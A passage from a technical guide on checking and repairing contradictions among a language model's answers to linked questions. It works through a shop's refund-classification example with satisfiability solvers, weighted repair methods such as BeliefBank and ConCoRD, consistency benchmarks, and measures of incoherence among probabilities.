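Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy, not contradictions, and many of their criteria, such as syntax and vocabulary, have no logical link. Their results don't show whether whole-rubric grading would stop a model from accepting a drug's dose while rejecting the drug itself. They also did not test whether questions sent to a decision model in one request influence each other. *Prism-1* answers that question for Jev, but not for Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model Rao and Callison-Burch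 studied.

### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | How to ask | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on several linked answers | Together, with the whole question set in one prompt | The model can fit the answers to each other |
| Grading on criteria with no logical link | Apart, unless a test shows that grouping is as accurate | Grouping can't prevent contradictions here and may let one judgment color another |
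| Checking an earlier answer | Apart, in a new chat | A model that sees its earlier answer can simply agree with it |

A long list of questions may need more than one of these arrangements. If the shop also wants to know whether the customer is angry and whether the parcel arrived late, it can put the four refund questions in one prompt and ask the other two separately. Within the refund prompt, the question the model answers most reliably should come first, because its answer may influence the later ones. The software should still check the answers for contradictions, since even the best model in the test by Filbry and colleagues contradicted itself once in a single chat.

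### A pilot with 50 cases

The shop can test both modes on 50 of its own messages. It should include some unclear ones, because easy messages may produce too few contradictions to compare. A person who knows the refund policy answers the four questions for each message before seeing the model's answers. The shop then runs the same model with the same settings and definitions in both modes, preferably on the same day. One run takes 200 calls if the questions are asked separately and 50 if they are asked together. Running each mode twice shows how much the answers vary within the same mode.

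In the grouped prompt, the shop can label the questions, shuffle them for each message and require one answer per label, as Andrews and Sarkar did. Shuffling stops any one question from always coming first, and the labels make missing answers easy to find. If the shop plans to use a fixed order later, it should test that order too.

Suppose one run in each mode gives these (invented) results:

| | Apart | Together |
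| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a contradiction | 21 | 2 |
| Messages with all four answers right | 27 | 38 |
| Messages with consistent but wrong answers | 2 | 10 |
| Single answers right, out of 200 | 168 | 170 |
| Cost | $0.20 | $0.11 |

The two modes get almost the same number of single answers right, but asking apart spreads its errors over more messages. If the software acts without human help, asking together is better, because it handles 38 messages correctly instead of 27. If a person reads every message whose answers contradict each other, asking apart leaves errors unnoticed in only 2 messages, compared with 10 for asking together, but the person has to read 21 messages instead of 2.

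Fifty messages are enough to reveal a large difference in contradictions, but not a small one. The shop should count the messages on which only one mode produces a contradiction. If there are ten such messages and the modes are equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 has a probability of about 2%, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11%. A mode that produces no contradictions in the pilot may still produce some later. If it contradicts itself on 6% of messages, it has about a 5% chance of producing no contradictions in 50.

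Small differences in accuracy are even harder to detect. The 1.5 points that Luna gained from whole rubrics would be only three answers out of 200. If the pilot shows no clear difference in accuracy, the shop can choose by the number of contradictions, the cost, and how many messages its staff have time to read.

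## Finding and repairing contradictions among yes/no answers

A person can check 50 messages for contradictions by eye, but the shop needs a program to check every message it receives. If the shop has written down how its questions are related, the program can prove whether a set of yes/no answers contains a contradiction. Repairing a contradiction is harder because the proof doesn't show which answer is wrong.

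### Checking answers with a solver

The program first turns each answer into a logical statement. Let R stand for "the customer is asking for a refund", F for "a full refund", P for "a partial refund" and N for "no refund". A yes becomes the claim itself and a no becomes its denial. At a threshold of 0.5 the shop's answers were yes, yes, no and yes, so they become

R, F, not P, N

The program then adds the relations, which are the same for every message:

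- If F, then R.
- If P, then R.
- If R, then F or P.
- Not both F and P.
- N exactly when not R.

Finally, it passes all nine statements to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds a way to make them all true or proves that none exists. Here N and the last relation make R false, but the first answer makes R true, so the solver reports a contradiction.

With four questions, the solver could try all sixteen combinations of true and false. For larger sets, it follows the consequences of each statement, as in the step from N to "not R", which rules out many combinations at once. Language models are a poor substitute for a solver, since in one task from *LogiConBench* (2026), models had to find every consistent way of labelling a list of statements, and the best of 14 models got the complete answer right only 34% of the time.

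If a set has 40 answers, it doesn't help much to know that they conflict somewhere. The program can narrow the conflict down to a minimal conflicting group, which is a group of answers that can't all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. A simple way to find one is to take out the answers in turn and put back only those that the conflict needs:

| Answer taken out | Do the remaining answers still conflict? | What the program does |
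| --- | --- | --- |
| "Refund": yes | Yes | Leaves it out |
| "Full refund": yes | No | Puts it back |
| "Partial refund": no | Yes | Leaves it out |
| "No refund": yes | No | Puts it back |

The result is the pair "full refund: yes" and "no refund: yes". If the program had removed "full refund" first, it would have found the pair "refund: yes" and "no refund: yes" instead. These two pairs are the only minimal conflicting groups in the shop's answers.

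For long lists, a faster method called QuickXplain repeatedly splits the list in half. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that, for a conflict of a given size, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The saving matters little when a solver does the checks, but a lot when every check is a paid call to a language model.

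### Checking free text

The solver depends on relations that someone has written down. When answers are free text, or come from questions that nobody planned as a set, a program can estimate the relations with a natural language inference model. The program turns each question and answer into a sentence, such as "The customer is asking for a refund", and runs the model on every pair of sentences. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

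Checking answers in pairs, however, does not catch every contradiction. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives the example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. The same is true of the shop's answers when they describe a refund that is neither full nor partial.

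Checking answers in pairs also produces false alarms. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if a model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of consistent pairs, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 60% of consistent sets. Song and colleagues compared checking pairs with giving a model the whole set, using a score that is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0.5 for guessing. In one collection, every contradictory set contained two answers that directly contradicted each other, so checking pairs could in principle reveal every contradiction. GPT-4o scored only 0.57 when checking pairs, against 0.93 with whole sets. In a harder collection, where some contradictions appeared only when three statements were considered together, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 with pairs and 0.92 with whole sets.

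Models also have trouble judging a long set of statements all at once. When He et al. gave models groups of 30 statements and asked for the largest consistent selection, the models tended to discard too many. On groups built from one fact-checking collection, Mistral Large kept only 60% of the statements that belonged in the selection, and Claude 4 kept 88%. Both kept 98% when the researchers instead asked about smaller groups chosen by the QuickXplain algorithm and removed only enough statements to resolve each conflict. However, the share of Claude's kept statements that belonged in the selection fell from 95.6% to 93.8%.

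A third approach is to translate free text into logic. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models for moral advice on slightly varied versions of the same dilemma. Google's Gemini and human annotators translated the replies into formal statements about what is obligatory or permitted, and the researchers compared these statements in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs were contradictory, depending on the scenario and the ethical theory the model had to follow. Some of these contradictions may come from the translation, which takes judgment.

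The shop needs none of this, because its answers are already yes or no and a person can write its five relations in a few minutes.

### Three measures of contradiction

To compare models or methods, the shop needs to summarise the results of many checks. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, define three useful measures:

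| Measure | Definition | Value for the shop's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-level consistency | The share of question sets whose answers contain no contradiction | This set counts as inconsistent |
| Contradiction density | The share of answers that turn a consistent set of earlier answers into an inconsistent one | 1 answer in 4 |
| Revision cost | The average number of answers that must change to make a set consistent | 1 |

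In the invented pilot, the answers contradicted each other for 21 of 50 messages when the shop asked its questions separately, and for 2 of 50 when it asked them together. Set-level consistency was therefore 58% and 96%, respectively.

Contradiction density depends on the order of the questions. In the shop example, the contradiction appears with the last answer, but it would appear with the second if "no refund" came second. Revision cost does not depend on the order, and it distinguishes a set with one bad answer from a set with ten.

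Some studies define "consistency" as the share of individual relations that hold, which is a much easier standard to meet than having no contradictions in a set. A system that satisfies 95% of its relations could still have a contradiction in every set if each set contains twenty relations.

### From census forms to language models

Statistical offices were repairing contradictory answers on census forms long before language models existed. They once did this with large collections of if-then rules. In 1976 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and David Holt proposed a general principle instead, which was to change as few answers as possible to make the form satisfy every consistency rule.

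Suppose a form describes a divorced boy under 15 with a post-secondary education who is the wife of the head of the household. This breaks at least four rules:

- A wife can't be male.
- A wife must be married.
- A child under 15 can't have been married.
- A child under 15 can't have a post-secondary education.

No single answer is involved in all four rules, but each rule involves either the person's age or their relation to the head of the household, so changing those two answers is enough. The office then replaces them with values from a similar form that breaks no rules.

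Fellegi and Holt also derived the rules that follow from the written ones, because the written rules alone can mislead about which answer to change. The shop's answers break only one of its five written relations, the one between "refund" and "no refund", but changing "refund" to no would still leave a customer who wants both a full refund and no refund. The answers also break the derived rule that "full refund" and "no refund" exclude each other. "No refund" is the only answer involved in both broken rules, so it is the only one the shop can change on its own to restore consistency. In terms of the solver, the smallest repair is the smallest set of answers that includes at least one from every minimal conflicting group.

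Choosing a repair only by the number of changes treats uncertain and confident answers alike. Statistical offices can instead weight each answer by its reliability and change the set with the lowest total weight. But *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* warns that the effect of changing these weights is generally hard to predict, and that there may be no single set of weights that reproduces what human editors do. It also mentions correcting known systematic errors with special rules before the general repair, although this may require many rules. If the shop knows that its model answers yes to "no refund" too often, it should likewise correct that first.

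In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied weighted repair to a language model's answers. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants, and collected 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Changing an answer incurred a penalty based on the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule incurred a penalty too. A solver then looked for the combination of answers with the lowest total penalty, a problem called weighted MaxSAT.

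In one case, Macaw answered yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Changing the first answer to no would have contradicted other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver changed the second. Across all questions, repair raised the F1 score from 69 to 86 out of 100. F1 combines the share of yes answers that were right with the share of true claims that got a yes. After repair, about 95% of the applicable rules held.

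This method suited Macaw's errors, which were mostly false yeses. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. False yeses tend to contradict each other when many of the rules forbid a thing from being both X and Y. A model that missed true claims instead would have broken such rules less often, leaving fewer contradictions to detect.

BeliefBank needed its rules in advance. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presented ConCoRD, which uses a language-inference model to estimate the logical relations between answers. In one example, a model gives Tbilisi as its most probable answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The language-inference model detects the conflict, and a solver changes the capital of Afghanistan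 to Kabul, the model's second choice.

ConCoRD chooses the set of answers with the highest score. The score is the product of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), of each claim that the set accepts and 1 − *r* for each relation that it breaks, where *r* is the language-inference model's confidence in that relation. Two settings, tuned on examples with known answers, determine how much weight the relations get relative to the answers and which uncertain relations to ignore. On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 83 to 91. This starting point differs from BeliefBank's, so the two systems' results are not comparable. On questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 66% to 71% and another's from 78% to 80%.

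### Repairing the refund answers

The shop's relations hold without exception, so it can leave out the factors for broken relations and compare only the three possible cases. For each case, it multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the answers that would be right. For a full refund, these are yes to "refund", yes to "full", no to "partial" and no to "no refund":

0.55 × 0.62 × 0.70 × 0.49 = 0.117

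The shop can get the same ranking by giving each change a penalty. The penalty for changing an answer is ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), where *c* is the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The penalty is zero when *c* is 0.5 and rises steeply as *c* approaches 1.

| What the customer wants | Product of the probabilities | Answers that change | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full refund | 0.117 | "No refund" | 0.04 |
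| No refund | 0.061 | "Refund", "full refund" | 0.69 |
| Partial refund | 0.031 | "Full refund", "partial refund", "no refund" | 1.38 |

The best repair changes only the answer to "no refund", from yes to no. The final answers then describe a customer who wants a full refund. This repair makes the yes/no answers consistent but doesn't fix the incoherent probabilities, which require a separate method.

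Here the repair with the lowest penalty also makes the fewest changes, but another message might get probabilities of 0.52 for "refund", 0.51 for "full refund", 0.05 for "partial refund" and 0.95 for "no refund". The yes/no answers are the same as before, so the smallest repair again changes "no refund", even though its probability is so high. The products favor "no refund", at 0.212 against 0.013 for "full refund". If the shop used the probabilities themselves as penalties, as BeliefBank essentially does, it would still make the wrong choice, because the penalty for changing one answer at 0.95 is smaller than the total for changing two at 0.52 and 0.51. Using odds avoids this mistake.

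Multiplying assumes that the errors in the four answers are independent. Even if they are, the product for a full refund is only 56% of the sum of the three products, compared with 29% for no refund and 15% for a partial refund. The repaired answers are therefore only weakly supported, even though they look certain.

### Tests of repair on newer models

Salla and colleagues tested solver-guided repair on 390 case files, each containing a short description with facts and rules on a subject such as scheduling, access rights or diagnosis. For each case, models answered several related questions with "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". A solver checked each new answer against the case and the earlier answers. If the solver found a contradiction, the model received the conflicting statements and had up to two attempts to revise its answer.

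These are the results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Accuracy | Set-level consistency | Time, compared with asking once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask each question once, separately | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Take the majority of 20 runs | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Check with a solver | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Check with a solver and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

The majority vote was as accurate as the repair, but it settled each question separately and so left a contradiction in more than a third of the sets.

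Most of the gain in consistency came from the solver's check. Averaged over five models, set-level consistency was 52% without a solver and 84% when the program replaced a contradicting answer with "unknown". It rose to 88% when the model could try again without being shown the conflicting group, and to 91% when it was shown the group.

Salla and colleagues compare repair with asking each question separately, which may make repair look better than it would against a stronger baseline. They also describe a sequential baseline, in which the model sees its earlier questions and answers as it would in a chat. They warn that early errors may spread, but report no results for it. Filbry and colleagues found that a single chat prevents most contradictions among forecasts, so the shop can't tell from Salla and colleagues' study how much a solver would help if the questions were already asked together.

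*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on 3,200 sets in which the model accepted some premises in separate questions and then had to judge a conclusion that follows from them. Failure rates ranged from 17% to 58%. Repeating the questions and reminding the model of the premises roughly halved the failures of the best models. GPT-4's rate, for example, fell from 18.7% to 9.1%, so answers still need to be checked even when the model is given reminders.

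*LogicVault* (2026) describes a system much like the one by Salla and colleagues. This system also returns the minimal conflicting group to the model. Across six models and 500 scenarios, it reduced contradictions by 78% and made individual answers more accurate.

Repair based on language inference has had smaller effects. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduced ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets containing 1,904 logically related questions, and tested 18 models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 had the highest set-level consistency, at only 46.7%, though it answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly. Repair raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. It also raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points.

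Ordinary errors could produce the gap between 83.0% and 46.7%, without any special weakness in logic. The sets have 3.9 questions on average. If each answer is independently right 83% of the time, all the answers in a set of that size are right about 49% of the time, which is close to GPT-4.1's consistency.

That explanation does not fit the results that Gu and Chen (2026) report in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 families of five questions, each with an original question and logically controlled rewordings of it. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right. If it had made independent errors at that rate on all five questions, about 95% of the families would have been free of errors, but it was consistent on only 60.3%. It did worst on contrapositives, which turn "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A", and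 on double negations. More reasoning effort raised its consistency to 85.4%, and the reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. A model's accuracy on plainly worded questions poorly predicts how many contradictions a solver will find.

### Repairing an order or a family tree

In some question sets, one simple rule governs hundreds of relations. For example, if Anna was born before Ben and Ben before Clara, then Anna was born before Clara. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested 12 models on such sets. The models compared, one pair at a time, the dates of 20 people or works and the positions of 20 American cities and 51 states or similar areas. They also had to work out the relations in a family tree of 11 people from ten given facts.

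To find contradictions among dates, the researchers drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. A loop, such as Anna before Ben, Ben before Clara and Clara before Anna, is a contradiction. The inconsistency score is the share of arrows that must change to remove all loops. Finding the smallest number of changes takes too long for large graphs, so the researchers used two approximations.

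The graph method ranks the items by how many arrows point at them and reverses every arrow that runs against this ranking. The energy method instead gives each item a position on a line. For every answer "*i* comes before *j*", it adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two positions. The penalty is zero once *j* lies at least one unit after *i*. The method moves the items a little at a time to reduce the total, and the final positions give the repaired order. The two methods produced nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.98.

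No model was fully consistent. When asked about the order of recent figures, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored about 1%, while most of the small models scored between 27% and 64%. In the family tree, DeepSeek-R1 made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. These models are now one or two generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

To test the repair itself, the researchers took the true positions of the states, reversed some of the relations at random and applied the energy method. It recovered almost the whole true order when few relations were reversed, and its results worsened as more were reversed. On real model answers, the graph method produced a recognisable map of the United States from GPT-4o's answers, but something close to a random scatter from those of the small model Qwen2-7B.

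Repair works here because each state appears in dozens of comparisons, so the correct answers outweigh a few random errors. The shop's four questions provide far less evidence. Systematic errors are also harder to outweigh. Many of the tested models made errors with negative longitudes, and a model that reversed every east–west comparison would produce a mirror image of the country without any contradictions.

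### How repairs go wrong

The solver can only check the statements it receives. If a program treats the answer "no" to "Is the customer asking for no refund?" as the claim "no refund", it will report contradictions that don't exist and miss real ones. Salla and colleagues checked their translations by hand and found that about 93% were correct. The errors included extra variables, missing conclusions and one answer with an unclear negation. For fixed yes/no questions, the shop can avoid this risk by writing the translation once and testing it on every possible answer.

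A false relation does more damage, because it can make the program change correct answers. For example, the rule that every refund is either full or partial becomes false once the shop offers store credit, and the solver will then change a correct answer for every customer who wants credit. Relations taken from general knowledge are especially risky. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced ConCoRD's estimated relations with BeliefBank's collected rules, Macaw's F1 score fell from 91 to 86. They suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly applying rules written in advance.

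Soft relations, which a program may break for a penalty, can instead leave contradictions in place. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to both a claim and its denial, and the language-inference model assigns a 90% probability that they conflict. Before any tuning, ConCoRD's formula gives a score of 19 × 19 × 0.1 ≈ 36 for accepting both and 19 for accepting one, so the contradiction stays. The shop should therefore treat its own definitions as unbreakable and use soft relations only for rules of thumb.

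Ties between repairs are common in small sets of answers. If the only conflict is between a claim and its denial, changing either one fixes it, so both repairs need the same number of changes. Similarly, if three answers about dates form a loop (A before B, B before C, C before A), reversing any one of them removes the contradiction. Comparing the answers' probabilities breaks most ties, but sometimes the margin is as small as the noise between two runs. A program that always resolves ties in favor of the first answer in its list will repeat the same kind of error.

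Repair can also overwrite a correct answer when several other answers count against it. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, which BeliefBank's rules treated as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together, these answers outweighed the correct one, so the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat.

Redundant questions make this more likely. Suppose the shop asks about a refund in three different wordings and the model, missing the customer's sarcasm, gives each a probability of 0.70. It also gives a correct 0.90 to "no refund". The products are

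refund: 0.70³ × 0.10 = 0.034

no refund: 0.30³ × 0.90 = 0.024

The repair chooses "refund". But the three answers repeat one misreading and should count only once. Counting them once would give 0.07 for "refund" and 0.27 for "no refund". The shop can reduce this risk by treating the answers to rewordings of the same question as one answer with their average probability.

The order of the questions can change the outcome when a program repairs answers as they arrive or skips questions. The method by Salla and colleagues favors earlier answers, so it would be more likely to keep a yes to "no refund" if that answer came first than if it came last. Allowing the method to change earlier answers too raised average set-level consistency from 89% to 91%. The shop has all four answers before it acts, so it should repair them together.

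### "Unknown" as a way out

A model that always answers "unknown" will never contradict itself, because "unknown" asserts neither yes nor no. Anyone reporting set-level consistency should therefore also report the share of "unknown" answers, and count "unknown" as wrong when the text determines the answer.

Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19% and conclude that their gains did not come from evasion. That is plausible for the full repair, in which the model can change a yes to a no, but hard to reconcile with the results for the check alone, which replaces contradicting answers with "unknown". In a second test with DeepSeek-R1, the check alone raised set-level consistency from 62% to 92%, while "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. The sets had about five questions on average, so making another 30% of them consistent by replacing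 at least one answer in each should have turned at least 6% of all answers into "unknown".

The solver can catch some unwarranted "unknown" answers if it also has rules for them. If the text doesn't settle whether the customer wants a refund, it doesn't settle whether the customer wants no refund either, so "unknown" to one question requires "unknown" to the other. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*. They found that models sometimes answer "unknown" even when the premises decide the matter. Their method asks about both a claim and its denial and picks a consistent pair of answers. If the right pair remains unclear, it asks narrower yes/no questions about whether the premises prove the claim or its denial. This reduced unnecessary "unknown" answers while still allowing "unknown" when the premises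 don't settle the question.

### Asking the model again or asking a person

The program can accept a repair without further questions when one case is far more probable than the others and a mistake would do little harm. The shop might require the best case to be at least ten times as probable as the next best. To choose this ratio, it can repair the answers for messages that a person has already labelled and count how often the repair is right at each ratio. For the original refund message the ratio is only 1.9, so the program should not accept the repair without further questions.

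Asking the model again makes sense when the message probably contains the answer and the conflicting group is small. The new prompt should contain the message, the definitions and the conflicting answers, and explain that the answers can't all be true. It should not name the solver's preferred repair, because the model may simply agree with it. Jev can't discuss its earlier answers, but the shop can send it one multiple-choice question with the options "full", "partial" and "none", or pass the message to a chat model. Two attempts are a sensible limit.

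A person should make the decision if the cases remain close after the second attempt, if many answers would have to change, or if the shop can't easily undo the result. Salla and colleagues abandon a repair that would withdraw more than three earlier answers. A person should also read messages for which the model's answer of "unknown" removes the conflict, since the customer still needs a reply.

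Human corrections help most when they are made early, if the program uses them to repair other answers. Kassner and colleagues let a person correct the wrong answers after the first tenth of the questions, which took about six corrections on average. Final accuracy and consistency were each two points higher, not counting the direct gain from these corrections.

The program should save the original answers along with the repaired ones, because a repaired set looks the same as one that never had a conflict. The original answers also show which conflicts recur. If hundreds of messages get yes to "refund" and no to both "full" and "partial", the shop should look for a missing option, such as store credit, before asking the model or its staff to resolve more of these conflicts.

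## Measuring incoherence among probabilities and confidence scores

Yes/no answers either contradict each other or don't, but probabilities can be slightly or severely incoherent. If "refund" gets 0.55 and "no refund" gets 0.46, their sum exceeds 1 by only 0.01, which the shop can ignore. If they get 0.95 and 0.90, at least one of the numbers is badly wrong. The shop therefore needs to measure how incoherent the probabilities are, either for each relation or for the whole set.

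### Residuals

The residual of a rule is the amount by which the probabilities miss it.

| Rule | Residual | Refund message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) − 1 | 0.55 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.06 |
| Partition | Sum of the probabilities − 1 | 0.62 + 0.30 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.43 |
| Implication (A implies B) | P(A) − P(B) if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
| Product rule | P(B) × P(A given B) − P(A and B) | 0.55 × 0.80 − 0.62 = −0.18 |

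The last row covers the case where the shop also asked "Given a refund request, is it for the full amount?" and got 0.80. The shop should average the signed residuals to look for a bias, but use their absolute values to measure size, because signed residuals of 0.06 and −0.06 average to zero.

A conjunction has a permitted range instead of a single right value:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

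The upper bound holds because two claims can't both be true more often than either one is. For the lower bound, suppose "full refund" has a probability of 0.62 and "angry" has 0.70. The first claim is then false with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.30, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.68. The probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.32. Any answer between 0.32 and 0.62 has a residual of zero, while an answer of 0.70 has a residual of 0.08, its distance from the nearer bound.

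Because that range is wide, many wrong answers pass the check. The check becomes exact if the shop also asks whether at least one of the claims is true, because P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B).

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), an early study of such exact rules, combined models' probability estimates into eight sums that should all equal zero. It tested four models, including GPT-4, on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. Sums that added as many probabilities as they subtracted were usually near zero. Sums with one extra added term were too high, and sums with two extra were higher still. People's answers show the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

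A pull toward 0.5 would explain the pattern. Suppose a model has coherent underlying probabilities but states

stated probability = (1 − 2*a*) × underlying probability + *a*

If *a* is 0.1, an underlying 0.9 becomes 0.82 and an underlying 0.1 becomes 0.18. Three probabilities that should sum to 1 then sum to 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1. But a claim and its denial still sum to exactly 1, so checking only such pairs would not reveal the shift toward 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths derive this formula from a theory in which people, and perhaps models, combine a few imagined cases with a prior expectation. They acknowledge that a rival theory based on random noise also fits their results.

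The pull doesn't explain the excess that Li and colleagues found in Jev's yes/no answers. For the three labels to sum to 1.14, *a* would have to be 0.14. The denials would then average 0.62, but the observed average was 0.67.

### Turning a confidence score into a probability

All these rules assume probabilities, so the shop must convert any confidence scores first. The conversion is simple if the score's definition is the probability that the chosen answer is right. For a yes/no question with confidence *c*,

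P(yes) = *c* if the answer is yes, and 1 − *c* if the answer is no

This turns the "no 0.93" in the Jevals ticket back into a 0.07 probability of yes. Some products need no conversion. For yes/no questions, Snowflake, for example, returns the probability that the statement is true.

With more than two options, the confidence score gives only the probability of the chosen option. In Thoughtworks' *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, a decision model called Laya labelled a document "legal" with a probability of 0.826, and its confidence score was also 0.826. Someone who saved only the label and the score would know that the other three options share the remaining 0.174, but not how it is divided among them.

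A score can also omit whether the answer was yes or no. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes a test that turned yes/no probabilities into a "derived certainty", the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of yes. A certainty of 0.90 can mean that the probability of yes is 0.90 or 0.10, so the software also needs the answer.

Jev's confidence score is harder to convert. The formula from Imperatrice and colleagues can be solved for the probability of the top option:

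*p* = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*) / *n*

With three options and a confidence of 0.70, this gives 0.80. But the formula doesn't fit an example in TypeSafe AI's official quickstart guide, where Jev assigns a ticket to one of three teams with probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 and a confidence of 0.596. The formula would make the confidence 0.76. A calculation based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, comes much closer. Dividing the entropy by its highest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.594, and rounding can account for the difference. The definition may have changed between versions. Nobody has to convert this score, because Jev returns the probabilities in the same response.

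Converting a score to a probability is guesswork if the score has no definition. If a chat model writes "no, confidence 70%", the 70% could be the probability that "no" is right, the probability of yes, or a general indication of confidence. The shop can prevent this ambiguity by asking for "the probability that the customer is asking for a refund". It can interpret scores it already has by comparing them with labelled messages. If 65% of the answers scored "8 out of 10" were right, the best estimate of the probability that such an answer is right is 0.65, not 0.80.

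Even numbers that a model's maker calls probabilities may need recalibrating. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that Jev gives the same answer to the same input at any two companies, even though they can receive different kinds of messages, so its probabilities can't match the frequencies at both. He recommends treating the probabilities as scores and recalibrating them on your own labelled examples. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev's answers were right 97.5% of the time when it gave them a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time at 0.6 to 0.7. Fitting a temperature, a single setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, on 50 labelled messages cut the error by a third.

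But recalibration can create incoherence. The usual temperature method for yes/no questions divides ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) by the temperature. With a temperature of 2, separate probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for "full", "partial" and "none" become 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, so their sum rises from 1 to 1.20. The shop should measure incoherence on the numbers that its software will use, after any recalibration.

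### "Cannot tell" answers

If "cannot tell" is one of the options, it counts as another outcome. Tom's Hardware gives the example of asking which remedy a customer prefers, with the options "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". If "unclear" gets 0.15, the other two should sum to 0.85. Likewise, the probabilities that a message clearly asks for a refund and that it clearly doesn't can sum to less than 1, but not to more.

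If the model declines to answer and gives no number, the shop should leave the question out of the calculation. Entering 0.5 would cause false alarms, since the values for three unanswered questions about a partition would sum to 1.5. As with answers of "unknown", the shop should report how often the model declines.

Some services return a second number instead of declining to answer. Blooio's *Bloobability* gives the probability that a conversation meets a written policy, and also estimates how likely it is that the question can be answered from the conversation. The coherence rules apply to the first number. The second, like an answer of "unknown", should be the same for a claim and its denial.

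In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) worked out the rules that probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" must follow. They trained classifiers on the internal states of 12 open models to estimate these probabilities for pairs of statements and for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". In the logic they use, such a sentence is neither true nor false when *x* is false. Its probability of "neither" must therefore be at least the probability that *x* is false, and its probability of "true" can't exceed the probability that *P* is true.

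At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the rules exactly, but the change needed to make the numbers coherent was typically small. The median change was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the definitions of words. Counting only exact coherence would not have shown this fourfold difference between cities and words. Some of the incoherence may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

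### Why passing every pairwise check is not enough

Suppose a model gives another message these probabilities:

| Question | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- |
| Refund | 0.60 |
| Full refund | 0.45 |
| Partial refund | 0.35 |
| No refund | 0.40 |

Probabilities can be coherent in every pair but incoherent as a set. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.60 and "no refund" 0.40, and its probabilities for "full" and "partial" refunds sum to 0.80. Every pair is coherent because "refund" and "no refund" sum to 1, "full" and "partial" are each less probable than "refund", and no two of the mutually exclusive answers "full", "partial" and "no refund" sum to more than 1. But every refund is either full or partial, so the probabilities of "full" and "partial" should sum to 0.60, the probability of "refund".

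Checking three answers at a time would catch this error but miss others. If exactly one of four labels applies and each gets 0.30, any three sum to 0.90, which is allowed, but all four sum to 1.20 instead of 1. Any list of separate checks can miss a conflict that involves more answers than its largest check covers.

Residuals also give the shop several numbers instead of a single score. The original message has residuals of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.43. Adding them would count some errors twice, because the same answers occur in several rules.

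### The largest guaranteed profit

Betting provides a way to measure incoherence across the whole set of probabilities. Suppose the model must buy and sell bets at its stated probabilities, with anyone and in any amount. A bet on "full refund" costs 0.62 and pays 1 if the customer wants a full refund. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit for whoever trades against the model, whatever the customer wants.

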